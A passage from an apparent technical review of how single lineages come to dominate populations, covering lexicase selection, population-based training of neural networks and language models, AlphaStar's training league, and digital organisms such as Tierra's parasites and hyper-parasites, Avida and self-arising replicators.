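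### When one parent dominates a generation

Lexicase selection sometimes picks one program as a parent far more often than any other, even though it favours different programs on different tests. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector call this hyperselection. In *The Impact of Hyperselection on Lexicase Selection* (2016), they described cases in which a single program won more than 90 percent of the parent selections in a generation.

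The experiments covered nine introductory programming problems, with 100 runs per problem and 1,000 programs per run. On seven of the problems, some program received at least 5 percent of a generation's selections at least once every ten generations on average. Shares of 10 percent or more occurred at least once every 25 generations. With tournaments of seven programs, no program ever received as much as 5 percent, because even the best program can win only the tournaments it enters.

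Successful lexicase runs often had more hyperselection than unsuccessful ones. On one text-formatting problem, shares of 5 percent or more were over five times as common in successful runs. This suggested that the method might work because it concentrated on one promising parent.

Helmuth and colleagues built a selection method that favours the same programs as lexicase selection but limits how often each can win. In every generation, it first runs lexicase selection 2,000 times and ranks the programs by how often they win. It then picks the parents in tournaments of seven, using that ranking in place of total error. No program received 5 percent or more of the selections in any generation.

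The limited version succeeded in 333 of 900 runs across the nine problems, compared with 296 for ordinary lexicase selection and 86 for tournaments on total error. It did not differ significantly from ordinary lexicase on any single problem. Helmuth and colleagues conclude that lexicase selection works because of which programs it chooses, and that the extreme shares are not necessary.

Hyperselection also didn't cause a lasting loss of variety. In three closely examined runs, the number of distinct error patterns dropped sharply after one program dominated a generation, then recovered within a few generations. However, the experiment limited only single programs, so a group of programs with identical errors could still have received a large share between them.

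### Specialists and variety

A specialist does very well on some tests and badly on others, like A and B in the example. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, in *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection*, recall a run in which 45 programs solved a text-editing problem in the same generation. All 45 had the same parent, and both that parent and its own parent ranked in the worst quarter of their generations by total error. Tournament selection would probably have discarded this family shortly before it succeeded.

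A single run is weak evidence, so the researchers tested the idea on eight problems by deleting the programs with the worst total error before choosing parents, keeping from 10 to 100 percent of the population. Lexicase selection solved fewer problems as the filter became stricter, and the trend was significant on all eight. Tournament selection showed a significant trend on only two, since it rarely picks low-ranked programs. When the researchers repeated the lexicase runs with a newer, more effective mutation method, the trend remained on five problems. It is still unclear how the descendants of specialists become programs that pass every test.

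Deleting low-ranked programs usually reduced variety of behaviour along with the success rate. On one problem, computing the average of a list, it increased variety but still reduced the success rate. Helmuth and colleagues also cite work in which novelty search, which rewards unusual behaviour, maintained more variety than lexicase selection but solved fewer problems. They conclude that variety is a sign of wide exploration but not a direct cause of success.

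Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2015), in *Lexicase selection for program synthesis*, compared lexicase selection with tournament selection and with fitness sharing, which gives more credit for passing tests that few programs pass. Under lexicase selection, typically at least three quarters of the programs had different error patterns. Under the other two methods, that share rarely reached half, and they solved fewer problems.

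The team had also expected lexicase selection to maintain distinct groups of programs that were good at different tests, but the number of groups was a poor predictor of success. Lexicase selection had very few groups on two problems that it solved in more than 70 of 100 runs, and many groups on another that it never solved.

### Code growth

A lineage can also use more compute without gaining places if its programs get longer. Subtree crossover tends to produce code growth, often called bloat, which is an increase in program size without a matching improvement in score. If each node runs once per test, the 124-node parity programs in Gustafson's ordinary runs take about 50% more compute to test than the 83-node programs under lineage selection. This is not seizure, because the algorithm normally runs every program to the end. A long program slows the experiment but doesn't take processor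 time from other programs.

Extra code is sometimes useful. On the parity problem, Gustafson found that larger programs tended to score better, perhaps because a solution must use every input and longer programs are more likely to include them all.

To limit program growth directly, McPhee and Hopper allowed at most ten levels per tree and, on three of their problems, preferred the smaller of two programs that performed equally well. Removing that preference in five quartic runs did not significantly change the loss of variety.

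The way parents are chosen also affects training time. In *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026), lexicase selection beat a Pareto tournament, which weighs several goals at once, on 10 datasets and lost on 2. But training was much faster with the Pareto tournament, partly because it chose simpler parents, whose offspring took less time to test.

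Another way to save compute is to score programs on only a subset of the tests in each generation. Earlier studies had shown that this benefits lexicase selection. In *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023) found that it also significantly improved success rates under the three other selection methods they tried.

When compute has a price, selection can favour using less of it, sometimes at the expense of the task. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem, while accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. The market charged agents only for what they wrote, and those that wrote less also tended to make more mistakes.

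## Population-based training of neural networks

The programs that McPhee and Hopper bred could improve only through selection and crossover. Population-based training (PBT) combines selection with gradient descent, which keeps adjusting each neural network's weights between rounds of selection. Many networks learn in parallel, and copies of the stronger ones periodically replace the weaker ones.

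Population-based training is mainly a way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns. The best known is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. The usual baseline is random search, which trains many networks with randomly chosen settings and keeps the best. Random search gives every network the same share of compute, even if it stops improving early.

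### How the method works

In the version that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced, each worker (the hardware that trains one network) repeats four steps:

1. Train the network by gradient descent for a set number of steps.
2. Score it on the measure the researchers care about, such as points in a game.
3. If the score is low compared with the rest of the population, copy the weights and settings of a better network.
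4. After copying, change the settings slightly, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and return to training.

"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" gives an example with two workers and two weights, a and b, which both start at 0.9. The score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), so the best value for each weight is zero. The first worker's settings let it reduce only a, and the second's let it reduce only b. Working alone, each gets one weight to zero and stops at a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one every four steps and then slightly changes its settings, both weights shrink and the score reaches 1.2. With only two workers, the first copy leaves a single lineage, but this does no harm because the workers can still learn in different directions.

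The method is meant to move compute to promising networks. Jaderberg and colleagues write that it ensures "intermediate good models are given more computational resources". This changes how the compute budget is shared, but it is not seizure, because the losing worker's own code compares the networks and overwrites that worker's network.

The copying rule affects how much luck matters. In one version, a worker picks a random rival and copies it only if the rival's last ten game scores are better by a statistically significant margin, which filters out some lucky results. Another version compares two networks and copies the higher scorer, however small the difference. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models a rule that favours high scorers more gradually. Under this rule, a network's chance of being copied is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a network one point ahead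 of another is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

Real runs are often asynchronous. Each worker compares its score with the latest ones in shared storage when it is ready, without waiting for slower workers. A "round" is then only an average. Asynchrony can also change which networks win. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, point out that comparing the latest networks favours those that have used more compute over those that have used it efficiently. A lineage could therefore spread partly because its settings make each training step faster.

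### What the family trees show

Jaderberg and colleagues published a family tree from each of two runs, one that trained image generators and one that trained players of Atari games. The image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. In each tree, all the final members descend from a single initial member.

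*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* interprets this takeover by a single lineage in two ways. The first is that the method is greedy. Each copy comes from a single parent, so the number of founding lineages can only fall and should eventually reach one. The second, more favourable interpretation is that the long survival of large rival groups suggests the method considered several promising solutions before settling on one.

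Neither reading requires the winning lineage to have been better. In the GAN run, 45 workers trained for a million steps and compared scores every 5,000 steps, or about 200 rounds. Drift alone would take roughly 150 rounds to leave one lineage in a population of that size, so luck could have produced the single ancestor by the end. Long-lived rivals are also normal under drift, where the last two lineages typically coexist for about half of the time it takes for one to take over.

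Selection probably mattered early in the GAN run, when scores were rising quickly. But scores and learning rates levelled off about halfway through, and after that the rankings may have depended much more on chance. Only a takeover before about round 60 would be good evidence of selection, so the most useful missing number is the round in which the last rival lineage died out.

Even clear evidence of selection would not show why the founder won. The 45 workers began with nine combinations of learning rates, each shared by five networks with different random weights. The founder may have had good learning rates or good initial weights, or its descendants may have picked up useful changes later.

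The Atari tree is harder to compare with drift. Jaderberg and colleagues report 1 to 10 million steps between comparisons in their game-playing experiments, and the Atari runs lasted 250 million steps, so there were between 25 and 250 rounds. They also tried several population sizes. If the tree shows the largest, with 80 workers, drift would need about 270 rounds for a takeover. A takeover within 25 rounds would then be strong evidence of selection, while one that took 250 would not. Almost every network in the GAN tree scored better than its parent, whereas some Atari networks scored far worse than theirs even late in training.

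### Why early winners can be poor long-term choices

A network that leads at one point in training may not lead later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) explains this problem through the learning rate. Good schedules often keep the rate high for much of training, so that the network can still make large changes, and lower it towards the end. But lowering it at any time tends to make the score jump immediately. PBT therefore copies networks whose learning rate fell early and eliminates those that might have done better with more time.

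They tested this by training networks to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training images. Each run had 50 workers. They then took the schedule of learning rates behind the best result and used it to train a new network from scratch:

| Source of the learning-rate schedule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| PBT | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 76.5% |
| Tuned by hand | 76.6% |

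The new network trained alone, so the five-point deficit comes from the schedule that PBT found, not directly from copying weights between networks.

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the workers into subpopulations. One runs ordinary PBT and ranks networks by their current scores. In the others, a network's rank depends on how fast it improves when an extra worker, called an evaluator, trains a copy of it with the settings of a greedier subpopulation. If the copy outperforms the evaluator's target, a network in that greedier subpopulation, the copy's weights replace the target's. A network that scores poorly at first can therefore survive long enough for its lineage to do well. The method relies on their explicit assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish ahead.

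The problem also arose in work by DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo on networks for driving tasks, described in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019). According to VentureBeat's *DeepMind and Waymo collaborate to improve AI accuracy*, PBT put networks that improved late at a disadvantage, so the researchers had networks compete only within subgroups and gave more unusual networks an advantage.

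### Longer training of simulated robots

If researchers stop a run early, it can look successful even though it has gone wrong. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) compared PBT with random search over a billion training steps on tasks from Brax, a physics simulator in which networks learn to control simulated bodies. Each population had 32 agents, and PBT replaced the bottom quarter with altered copies of the top quarter every million steps. Both methods could use a range of values for the learning rate and for a setting that encourages varied actions.

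They also tested their own method, MF-PBT, which splits the 32 agents into four groups of eight. Each group copies its best agents at a different interval: every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Agents in the slowest group therefore have 50 times as long to improve before selection as those in the fastest.

The scores below are for the best agent in the population. Each is an average over the middle half of the results from seven runs with different random seeds, which reduces the effect of unusually good or bad runs.

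| Task and length of training | Random search | PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, 50 million steps | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 |
| Walker2D, 1 billion steps | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
| Humanoid, 50 million steps | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 |
| Humanoid, 1 billion steps | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper, 50 million steps | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 |
| Hopper, 1 billion steps | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |

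PBT finished behind random search on four of the five tasks in the main comparison, Walker2D, Humanoid, Ant and HalfCheetah. On Walker2D, it was ahead after 50 million steps but improved by only about 1 percent over the next 950 million, while the random-search score more than doubled. On Humanoid, it was behind after both 50 million and 1 billion steps. On Hopper, it stayed marginally ahead throughout.

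Doulazmi and colleagues describe how PBT can get stuck on the Humanoid task. An agent can score fairly well by running on one leg, and any first attempt to change that gait greatly lowers its score. An agent that starts to learn a better gait will therefore score poorly at the next comparison, and PBT will replace it with a copy of a one-legged runner. In one such run, the score stopped improving after 340 million steps.

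Surviving lineages were not counted, but by the method used for the 45 workers, drift alone would leave one lineage among 32 agents after about 84 rounds. A billion steps contain 1,000 rounds, so the ordinary PBT populations almost certainly descended from one founder for most of the run. This includes the population on Hopper, where takeover did no visible harm compared with random search.

MF-PBT also loses founders, because it adds no new networks from outside, but it loses them more slowly. It also limits how the faster groups influence the slower ones. An agent in a faster group can copy both the weights and the settings of a better agent from a slower group. When a slower group imports from a faster one, it takes only the weights and combines them with the settings of its own best agent. When Doulazmi and colleagues let settings pass in both directions, results were worse on most tasks,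 especially Humanoid.

### Separating copying from tuning

PBT could have fallen behind because copying made the weights too similar, or because repeated selection pushed the learning rate too low. To separate these explanations, Doulazmi and colleagues ran PBT with every agent fixed at the same default settings, so it could only copy weights from strong agents to weak ones. The baseline was 32 agents that trained independently with the same settings.

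Because the learning rate never changes in this experiment, any shortfall must come from copying. PBT did worse than the independent agents on some tasks, so copying alone can do harm. But PBT did better on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where a lucky agent had discovered something useful and copying let other workers build on it.

PBT's worst failure in the main comparison was on Walker2D, but copying helped on that task when the settings were fixed. PBT failed there only when it could also tune the settings, which suggests that the learning rate fell too soon. Walker2D is therefore poor evidence that takeover by one lineage is harmful in itself. The tasks on which PBT fell behind with fixed settings are better evidence, although the experiment measured scores and not ancestry.

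Copying less often helped in both respects. When Doulazmi and colleagues ran ordinary PBT at each of the four intervals separately, most of the versions that copied less often finished ahead of random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Enlarging the population helped less reliably. Going from 32 to 80 agents improved PBT greatly on Hopper but did not solve the problem on Walker2D, and on Humanoid 64 agents did worse than 32. Doulazmi and colleagues suggest that a large population is likely to find, early on, a solution that looks promising but has limited potential, which copying then spreads to every agent.

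### When PBT beats its alternatives

The original experiments mostly showed clear gains. Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with the same number of workers training separately:

| Task | Workers | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a 3D game world | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
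| English-to-German translation (BLEU score) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The baseline was random search for the games and carefully tuned schedules for the last two tasks. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, PBT raised the score from 6,506 to 9,001 with 80 workers, but with 10 workers it did slightly worse than random search. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute such results to small populations losing variety and getting stuck.

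These gains are consistent with the later failures. The Atari runs had at most about 250 rounds of copying, compared with 1,000 in the billion-step runs on Brax, so there was less time for early choices to hurt performance. The tasks and learning algorithms also differed, and no experiment has varied only the number of rounds on the original games.

A broader comparison likewise found that whether greediness helps depends on the task. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) tested five variants of PBT on image classification and reinforcement learning. Some variants replace random changes in the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to predict which settings will work next. These tended to be greedier, which helped where quick gains led to good final results and hurt elsewhere, so no variant was best in both situations.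 They also found that the Bayesian variants are mathematically guaranteed only to approach the results of the greedy schedule, which may be worse than the best possible one.

In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, the same team (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) tried to avoid choosing the copying interval in advance. Their method starts with short intervals and doubles them whenever progress stalls. At each restart, half of the population receives new random weights, and the other half keeps scaled-down versions of the best weights with some noise added. The number of founding lineages can rise again because of the new networks, which is impossible in ordinary PBT.

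With eight networks per population and eight tasks, this method clearly beat all five earlier variants when their copying intervals were untuned. After tuning, one variant scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier variants did best with long intervals on Humanoid and short ones on Hopper, which fits the pattern in the billion-step experiment. FIRE PBT came last in the untuned comparison, probably because eight networks are too few to divide into useful subpopulations. Removing the new random weights from the restart method moderately worsened its results.

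However, a population with little variety can still perform well. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) trained populations on a series of tasks and measured how well they still performed an earlier task after learning the next. An eight-member PBT population had the least varied behaviour of three population methods on six of eleven tasks. Those six included the tasks on which it retained more of its earlier performance than any other reinforcement learning method tested.

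### Leagues for competitive games

In a competitive game, there may be no single best player to copy. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A's descendants fill the population, they no longer practise against C, and a new player that rediscovers C can beat them all.

Training leagues deal with this by keeping opponents that an ordinary population would discard. DeepMind used one for AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. The training program periodically saved a frozen copy of each player that was still learning and kept these copies as opponents. The main players met an old opponent more often if they tended to lose to it, so a player that had forgotten how to beat an old strategy got more practice against it.

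The league also had specialists called exploiters. Some trained only to find weaknesses in the current main players, and others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter could be useful without being a strong all-round player, because the main players learned to defend against its strategy. The program periodically reset exploiters to a network trained on human games, which let them search for new weaknesses.

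A frozen player uses some compute when it plays but none for further learning. The league can therefore preserve a strategy without giving its lineage a large share of the compute. Ancestry is a poor indicator of variety here, since many of the players descended from networks trained on the same human games and still learned to play very differently.

Keeping old networks helps only if they are different enough. Doulazmi and colleagues tested a version of PBT that saved the 16 best agents so far and periodically returned them to the population. On Humanoid, the saved agents soon all used the same limited solution, so returning them did not help the population move beyond it.

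### Recent use with language models

Xu and colleagues applied PBT to the later stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks and a program checks its answers. They call their version PBPT. They trained eight copies of the same model in parallel with PBPT and compared them with eight copies trained independently using the same amount of compute.

| Test accuracy or success rate (%) | Independent, average | PBPT, average | Independent, best | PBPT, best |
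|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (logic puzzles) | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron (mathematics, science and coding) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal tasks (using apps through code) | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

Here "best" means the model that scored highest on a separate validation set. The averages show how much PBPT improves weak runs, but comparing the best models is more useful to someone who needs only one. PBPT's best model was only slightly better than the best independent model on Enigmata, and it was worse on the harder AppWorld tasks. PBPT helped much more when the initial settings were poor. With such settings on Enigmata, the independent models averaged 40.9 percent, while PBPT reached 76.4 percent.

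Copying and tuning both mattered. On Nemotron, models that could change their settings but not copy one another averaged 52.2 percent. Xu and colleagues also combined the final settings of the PBPT population and used them to train new models independently. These models did better than the original independent models but worse than PBPT.

The method copies more cautiously than ordinary PBT. It replaces a model's weights with another model's only if the first model is in the bottom quarter and well behind the leader. If the gap is moderate, it changes only the model's settings. Xu and colleagues chose this partly because scores on small validation sets are noisy, and partly because frequent replacement reduces variety. They also compare models at equal running times, which removes the advantage asynchronous PBT gives to models that have used more compute.

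All eight models start from the same base model, so they share an ancestor before the run begins. Takeover here therefore means that every surviving model descends from one of the eight starting copies. One Enigmata run recorded 82 replacements, and if both the loser and the parent were chosen at random, about 49 would leave a single lineage on average. Takeover is therefore likely, but Xu and colleagues trace only the best model's ancestry, which doesn't show whether other lineages survived.

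Unusually, PBPT also keeps every evaluated model in storage, and an old one can become a parent again if its score matches or beats the current leader's. This makes such a takeover reversible, since a lineage with no living members could in principle return.

All of these experiments used fixed rules to choose which models to copy. Xu and colleagues also made preliminary attempts to have a language model choose, but the results were fragile and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In that arrangement, a learned system would control how much compute the other models get.

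## Digital organisms that compete for memory and processor time

A digital organism contains the instructions that copy it, whereas the networks in population-based training play no part in their own copying. The organism runs beside other self-copying programs on a simulated computer, so its code can affect their reproduction as well as its own. How much it can affect theirs depends mainly on whether the simulated computer lets one program read, run or overwrite another's code.

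### How Tierra works

Most earlier simulations of evolution used separate code to score the programs and copy the best ones. Ray thought this was too restrictive, because programs left to evolve freely would find ways of exploiting one another that no experimenter would think of. Tierra therefore has no score, and a program succeeds if it leaves copies before the system deletes it.

Each run starts with a single hand-written program, the 80-instruction ancestor. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how the operating system shares out memory and processor time. When a program asks for memory for its offspring, the system gives it a block that no other program can write to. But any program can read another's code and run it on its own processor.

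A routine called the slicer gives each program's virtual processor a turn in a repeating cycle. Ray could make all turns equally long, which favours short programs because they have less to copy, or make them proportional to program length, which removes that advantage.

Another routine, the reaper, deletes programs when memory runs short. New programs join the bottom of its queue, and it deletes from the top. A program usually moves up one place when it makes an error, and it can move down by carrying out certain difficult instructions correctly. The reaper therefore tends to delete old and faulty programs first.

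Variation comes from random errors. The system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. It also flips bits anywhere in memory at a slower rate, and occasionally makes an instruction give a slightly wrong result.

The ancestor only copies itself. It finds the addresses of its beginning and end, subtracts one from the other to get its length, allocates a block of memory of that length, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs fill the available memory and the system begins deleting programs.

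Programs find routines by pattern instead of by address. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the pattern 1100, and a program calls it by giving the complementary pattern, 0011. The computer then searches, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, for the nearest match, which can be in another program's code.

### From parasites to cheaters

Parasites arise when a flipped bit changes the pattern 1100 to 1110, which marks the program's end. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that part, so its offspring have no copying routine. They can still copy themselves by calling the routine of a complete program nearby. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run.

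The parasite runs the host's copying routine on its own processor and writes to its own memory, so this is not seizure. The host's code still works, and Ray notes that parasites harm their hosts only as competitors. Parasites compete well when all organisms get equally long turns, because they have little code to copy. But if hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, so their calls fail and the reaper deletes them. When Ray turned off mutation and ran parasites and ancestors together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles and neither took over.

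Some programs of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. A 51-instruction descendant of that parasite could persist among the resistant programs, although fourteen other 51-instruction programs could not.

Other hosts evolved a way to use the parasites. The ancestor's copying routine ends with an instruction that sends the processor back to whichever program called the routine. In the hyper-parasite, the routine instead ends with a jump into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, whereas the ancestor does so only once. When a parasite calls this altered routine, the takeover of its processor goes as follows:

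1. The parasite's processor holds the parasite's location and length, and starts to run the hyper-parasite's copying routine.
2. The routine copies the parasite, because the processor still holds the parasite's details.
3. The routine then jumps into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop, so the processor never gets back to the parasite's code.
4. The loop measures the hyper-parasite and writes its location and length over the parasite's details in the processor.
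5. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

After a hyper-parasite captures a parasite's processor, the slicer keeps giving that processor turns, but it now produces the hyper-parasite's offspring. In *hyper-parasites*, Ray (1996) depicts a hyper-parasite making two offspring at once, one with its own processor and one with the stolen one. If all turns are equally long, a hyper-parasite with its own processor and three captured ones gets four turns per cycle, compared with one for an ordinary program.

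By seizing the parasites' processors, hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and came to dominate the population completely. They could do this because, unlike the parasites, they could also reproduce alone. They could seize a processor only from a program that called their code, so they could not take processors from hosts that used their own copying routines. Their advantage over those hosts presumably came from the extra processors they captured while parasites were still common.

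The takeover left a population of closely related programs, and Ray argues that this allowed cooperation to evolve. Some programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only in groups. Such a program started measuring itself by jumping to a pattern at the end of the neighbour just before it in memory. The processor then continued past the end of the neighbour and into the first program's beginning. Sharing patterns helped make the programs 24 percent shorter than the ancestor.

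Cheaters only 27 instructions long then invaded these groups. The cooperating programs relied on passing the processor from one to another. A cheater that lay between two of them also seized the processor, by catching it during this handoff and loading the cheater's own location and length.

The sequence from parasites to cheaters took about a billion steps. Ray's account describes particular programs and does not report how many runs went through every stage. It is good evidence that programs that seize compute can evolve from one that only copies itself, but it does not show how often this happens.

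### Claiming extra time, and coexistence in Tierra

A program can also get more processor time without interacting with a rival's code. In one of Ray's runs, the length of each turn depended on how much memory a program had claimed. After 15 billion steps, he found a program that had only 36 instructions but claimed 72 places in memory, which doubled its processor time. Its copying loop had evolved to count down twice as fast to make up for the false length.

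This case lies between budget share and seizure. The system allocated processor time by rule, but the program's own action changed how much it got. Because the total was fixed, every other program lost a little.

Many improvements involved no exploitation. In runs that favoured short programs, one lineage shrank to 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with the ancestor's 839. Other runs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, even when Ray ran them for much longer.

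Different types of program usually coexisted, rather than one eliminating all the others. Within the first 100 million steps, the memory typically came to hold programs of about a dozen lengths, or size classes. The set of size classes changed over time, and each class contained many different programs.

Ray turned off mutation and put non-parasitic programs of different lengths in competition. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted, but the 79-instruction program eliminated a 93-instruction one after about 6 million steps. It eliminated an 89-instruction program in less than 1 million steps, because that program needed about 40 percent more steps than normal to copy itself. Programs therefore coexisted for a long time only when they differed little in efficiency.

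Parasites seemed to help more types survive. Ray started a community with 20 size classes of host, and after 30 million steps only the 8 smallest remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same community, 16 size classes remained, including the parasite. He compares the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence keeps one competitor from displacing the rest. He appears to have run each version only once.

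### Avida and limited resources

Avida, a later system, gives every program its own virtual machine. Its scheduler runs each program's instructions in proportion to a number called the program's merit, so a program with merit 200 runs twice as many instructions as one with merit 100 in the same period (Chow, 2005, *Speciation in Digital Organisms*). Programs raise their merit by reading numbers and outputting the correct result of a logic function, such as AND, regardless of how they compute it.

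Tierra's kind of parasitism cannot arise here, because a program runs only the code in its own machine. Each birth still replaces another program, but in Chow's experiments the software chose that program at random. A successful lineage gets more processor time because the scheduler gives more to programs that do useful computation, so this is a case of budget share.

If rewards are unlimited, Avida behaves much like an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Chow found that the rate of reproduction rose in steps as one fitter mutant after another spread through the population.

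In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues rewarded programs in populations of 3,000 for performing any of nine logic functions. Each function drew on its own limited resource, so the more programs performed it, the less each of them earned. Every run began with a single type of program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the functions.

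When programs that perform the same function split a fixed reward, rare types have an advantage. For example, suppose that 300 units of reward are available for each of two functions. If 2,900 programs perform the first function and 100 perform the second, those in the first group get about 0.1 units each, while those in the second get 3 units each and reproduce faster. The second group grows until programs in both groups get about the same reward, so neither type takes over.

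Chow and colleagues varied the supply of resources from 0.1 to 100,000 units per time step, with 25 runs at each level. The number of species was highest at intermediate levels, and no run ended with more than six. When the supply was very low, the rewards were too small to make performing a function worthwhile, so the programs lived on the basic energy they all received. When it was very high, there was enough of every resource for all the programs, so rare types no longer had an advantage. The fastest-reproducing type then took over, using only the simplest functions.

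The coexistence was stable, not just a slow takeover. In a community of six species, the team reintroduced each species at low numbers after the others had filled the population. Each one increased again, and all six soon settled at stable numbers. Under drift, a rare lineage is more likely to disappear than to recover.

Counting species in asexual populations requires a somewhat arbitrary rule. The team grouped programs by how many mutated ancestors separated them on the family tree, and Chow set the threshold so that three quarters of the runs with unlimited resources counted as having a single species. A count of two is therefore weak evidence of a real split. The count of six is more convincing because the programs were grouped only by ancestry, yet each of the six species used more of at least one resource than any other species did.

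All six species descended from the run's single founder, so their shared ancestry is less informative than the fact that branches which separated early survived to the end. The number of species was mostly stable, but a new species occasionally displaced two older ones at once.

Chow also repeated the experiment with founders that already used every resource. Their descendants again split into species that used different sets of resources, so coexistence didn't depend on starting with a program that lacked the nine functions.

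### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida begin with a hand-written program that can copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead began with random bytes and waited for replicators to appear.

Two precursors of later digital organisms date from around 1990. In Coreworld, programs shared one memory and a local supply of energy, and simple two-instruction replicators often took over. A more complex replicator that the experimenters added died out because of copying errors. In Walter Fontana's function gas, each program was a function that could take another function as its input. When two functions met, they produced a third, and the system removed one to keep the total constant. The gas often ended up containing only copies of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and so produces another identity function when applied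 to itself. Fontana banned this function in some experiments.

The 2024 experiments used 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs of 64 bytes each. In each round (epoch), the system picked random pairs of programs, joined each pair into a 128-byte string, ran it, and split it back into two programs. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and some of these wrote to the string. The system never scored, copied or deleted a program.

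A program can reproduce only by overwriting its partner's code, so each successful reproduction also takes over the partner's memory. One replicator used a loop to copy itself one byte at a time. The copy came out backwards but still worked because the program read the same in both directions.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced where bytes came from by giving each one a unique label, called a tracer token, which moved with the byte when a program copied it. McPhee and Hopper labelled the nodes of their programs in a similar way. A run began with about 8 million distinct tokens. If no replicator appeared, the number gradually fell to about 3 million. When a replicator spread, the number dropped suddenly and a few tokens came to dominate the soup.

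These tokens show that the surviving bytes had few origins, but the bytes may not all have come from one starting program, because interactions can assemble a replicator from several. The first replicator did not always win. In the run that the team studied most closely, it appeared at about epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through much of the soup, and a new family of replicators took over afterwards.

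The team compared four sets of 1,000 runs:

| Starting programs | Random mutation | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | Yes | 16,000 | 40% |
| All random | No | 16,000 | about 50% |
| All random | Yes | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one working replicator | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The low rate in the short random runs suggests that replicators were rarely present at the start. Replicators also arose in runs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, which shows that programs rewriting one another can produce a replicator without random changes to the code.

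The last row shows how easily a new replicator can disappear. Half of the time, the system puts it second in the pair, so its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. Better lineages in the Moran model face a similar risk while they are small. A replicator that survives this stage spreads quickly. If it doubles every epoch, it fills the soup in 17 epochs.

Replicators spread more slowly when programs can interact only with those nearby. On a grid of 32,400 programs, each limited to neighbours up to two places away, the time to spread grew with the length of the grid's sides instead of with the logarithm of the population. Different replicators could then survive in different areas and compete along the borders.

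A replicator that can take over may still be unlikely to appear. The team also tried SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, and no replicator arose even after billions of executions. But when they added a hand-written one, its copies often took over the soup quickly. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. They suggest that replicators this long are very unlikely to arise by chance.

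Some systems prevent replication even though they are powerful computers. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) designed a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to fixed local rules, in which small moving computers can carry out any computation. Each computer marks the cells it visits, and any other computer that enters a marked cell stops. Cotler et al. proved that no pattern that is non-trivial by their definition can replicate under these rules. Because a computer stops when it enters cells another has marked, it cannot pass on the information that a copy would need.

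### When replicators exchange or absorb code

A takeover is harder to define when programs acquire code from one another. In Tierra, Ray found that evolution could continue after he turned off mutation, because parasites' copying errors moved pieces of code between programs. He had not worked out the mechanism, but thought the parasites probably could not distinguish living programs from dead or unfinished ones. The 51-instruction parasite that overcame resistance contained seven inserted instructions of unknown origin.

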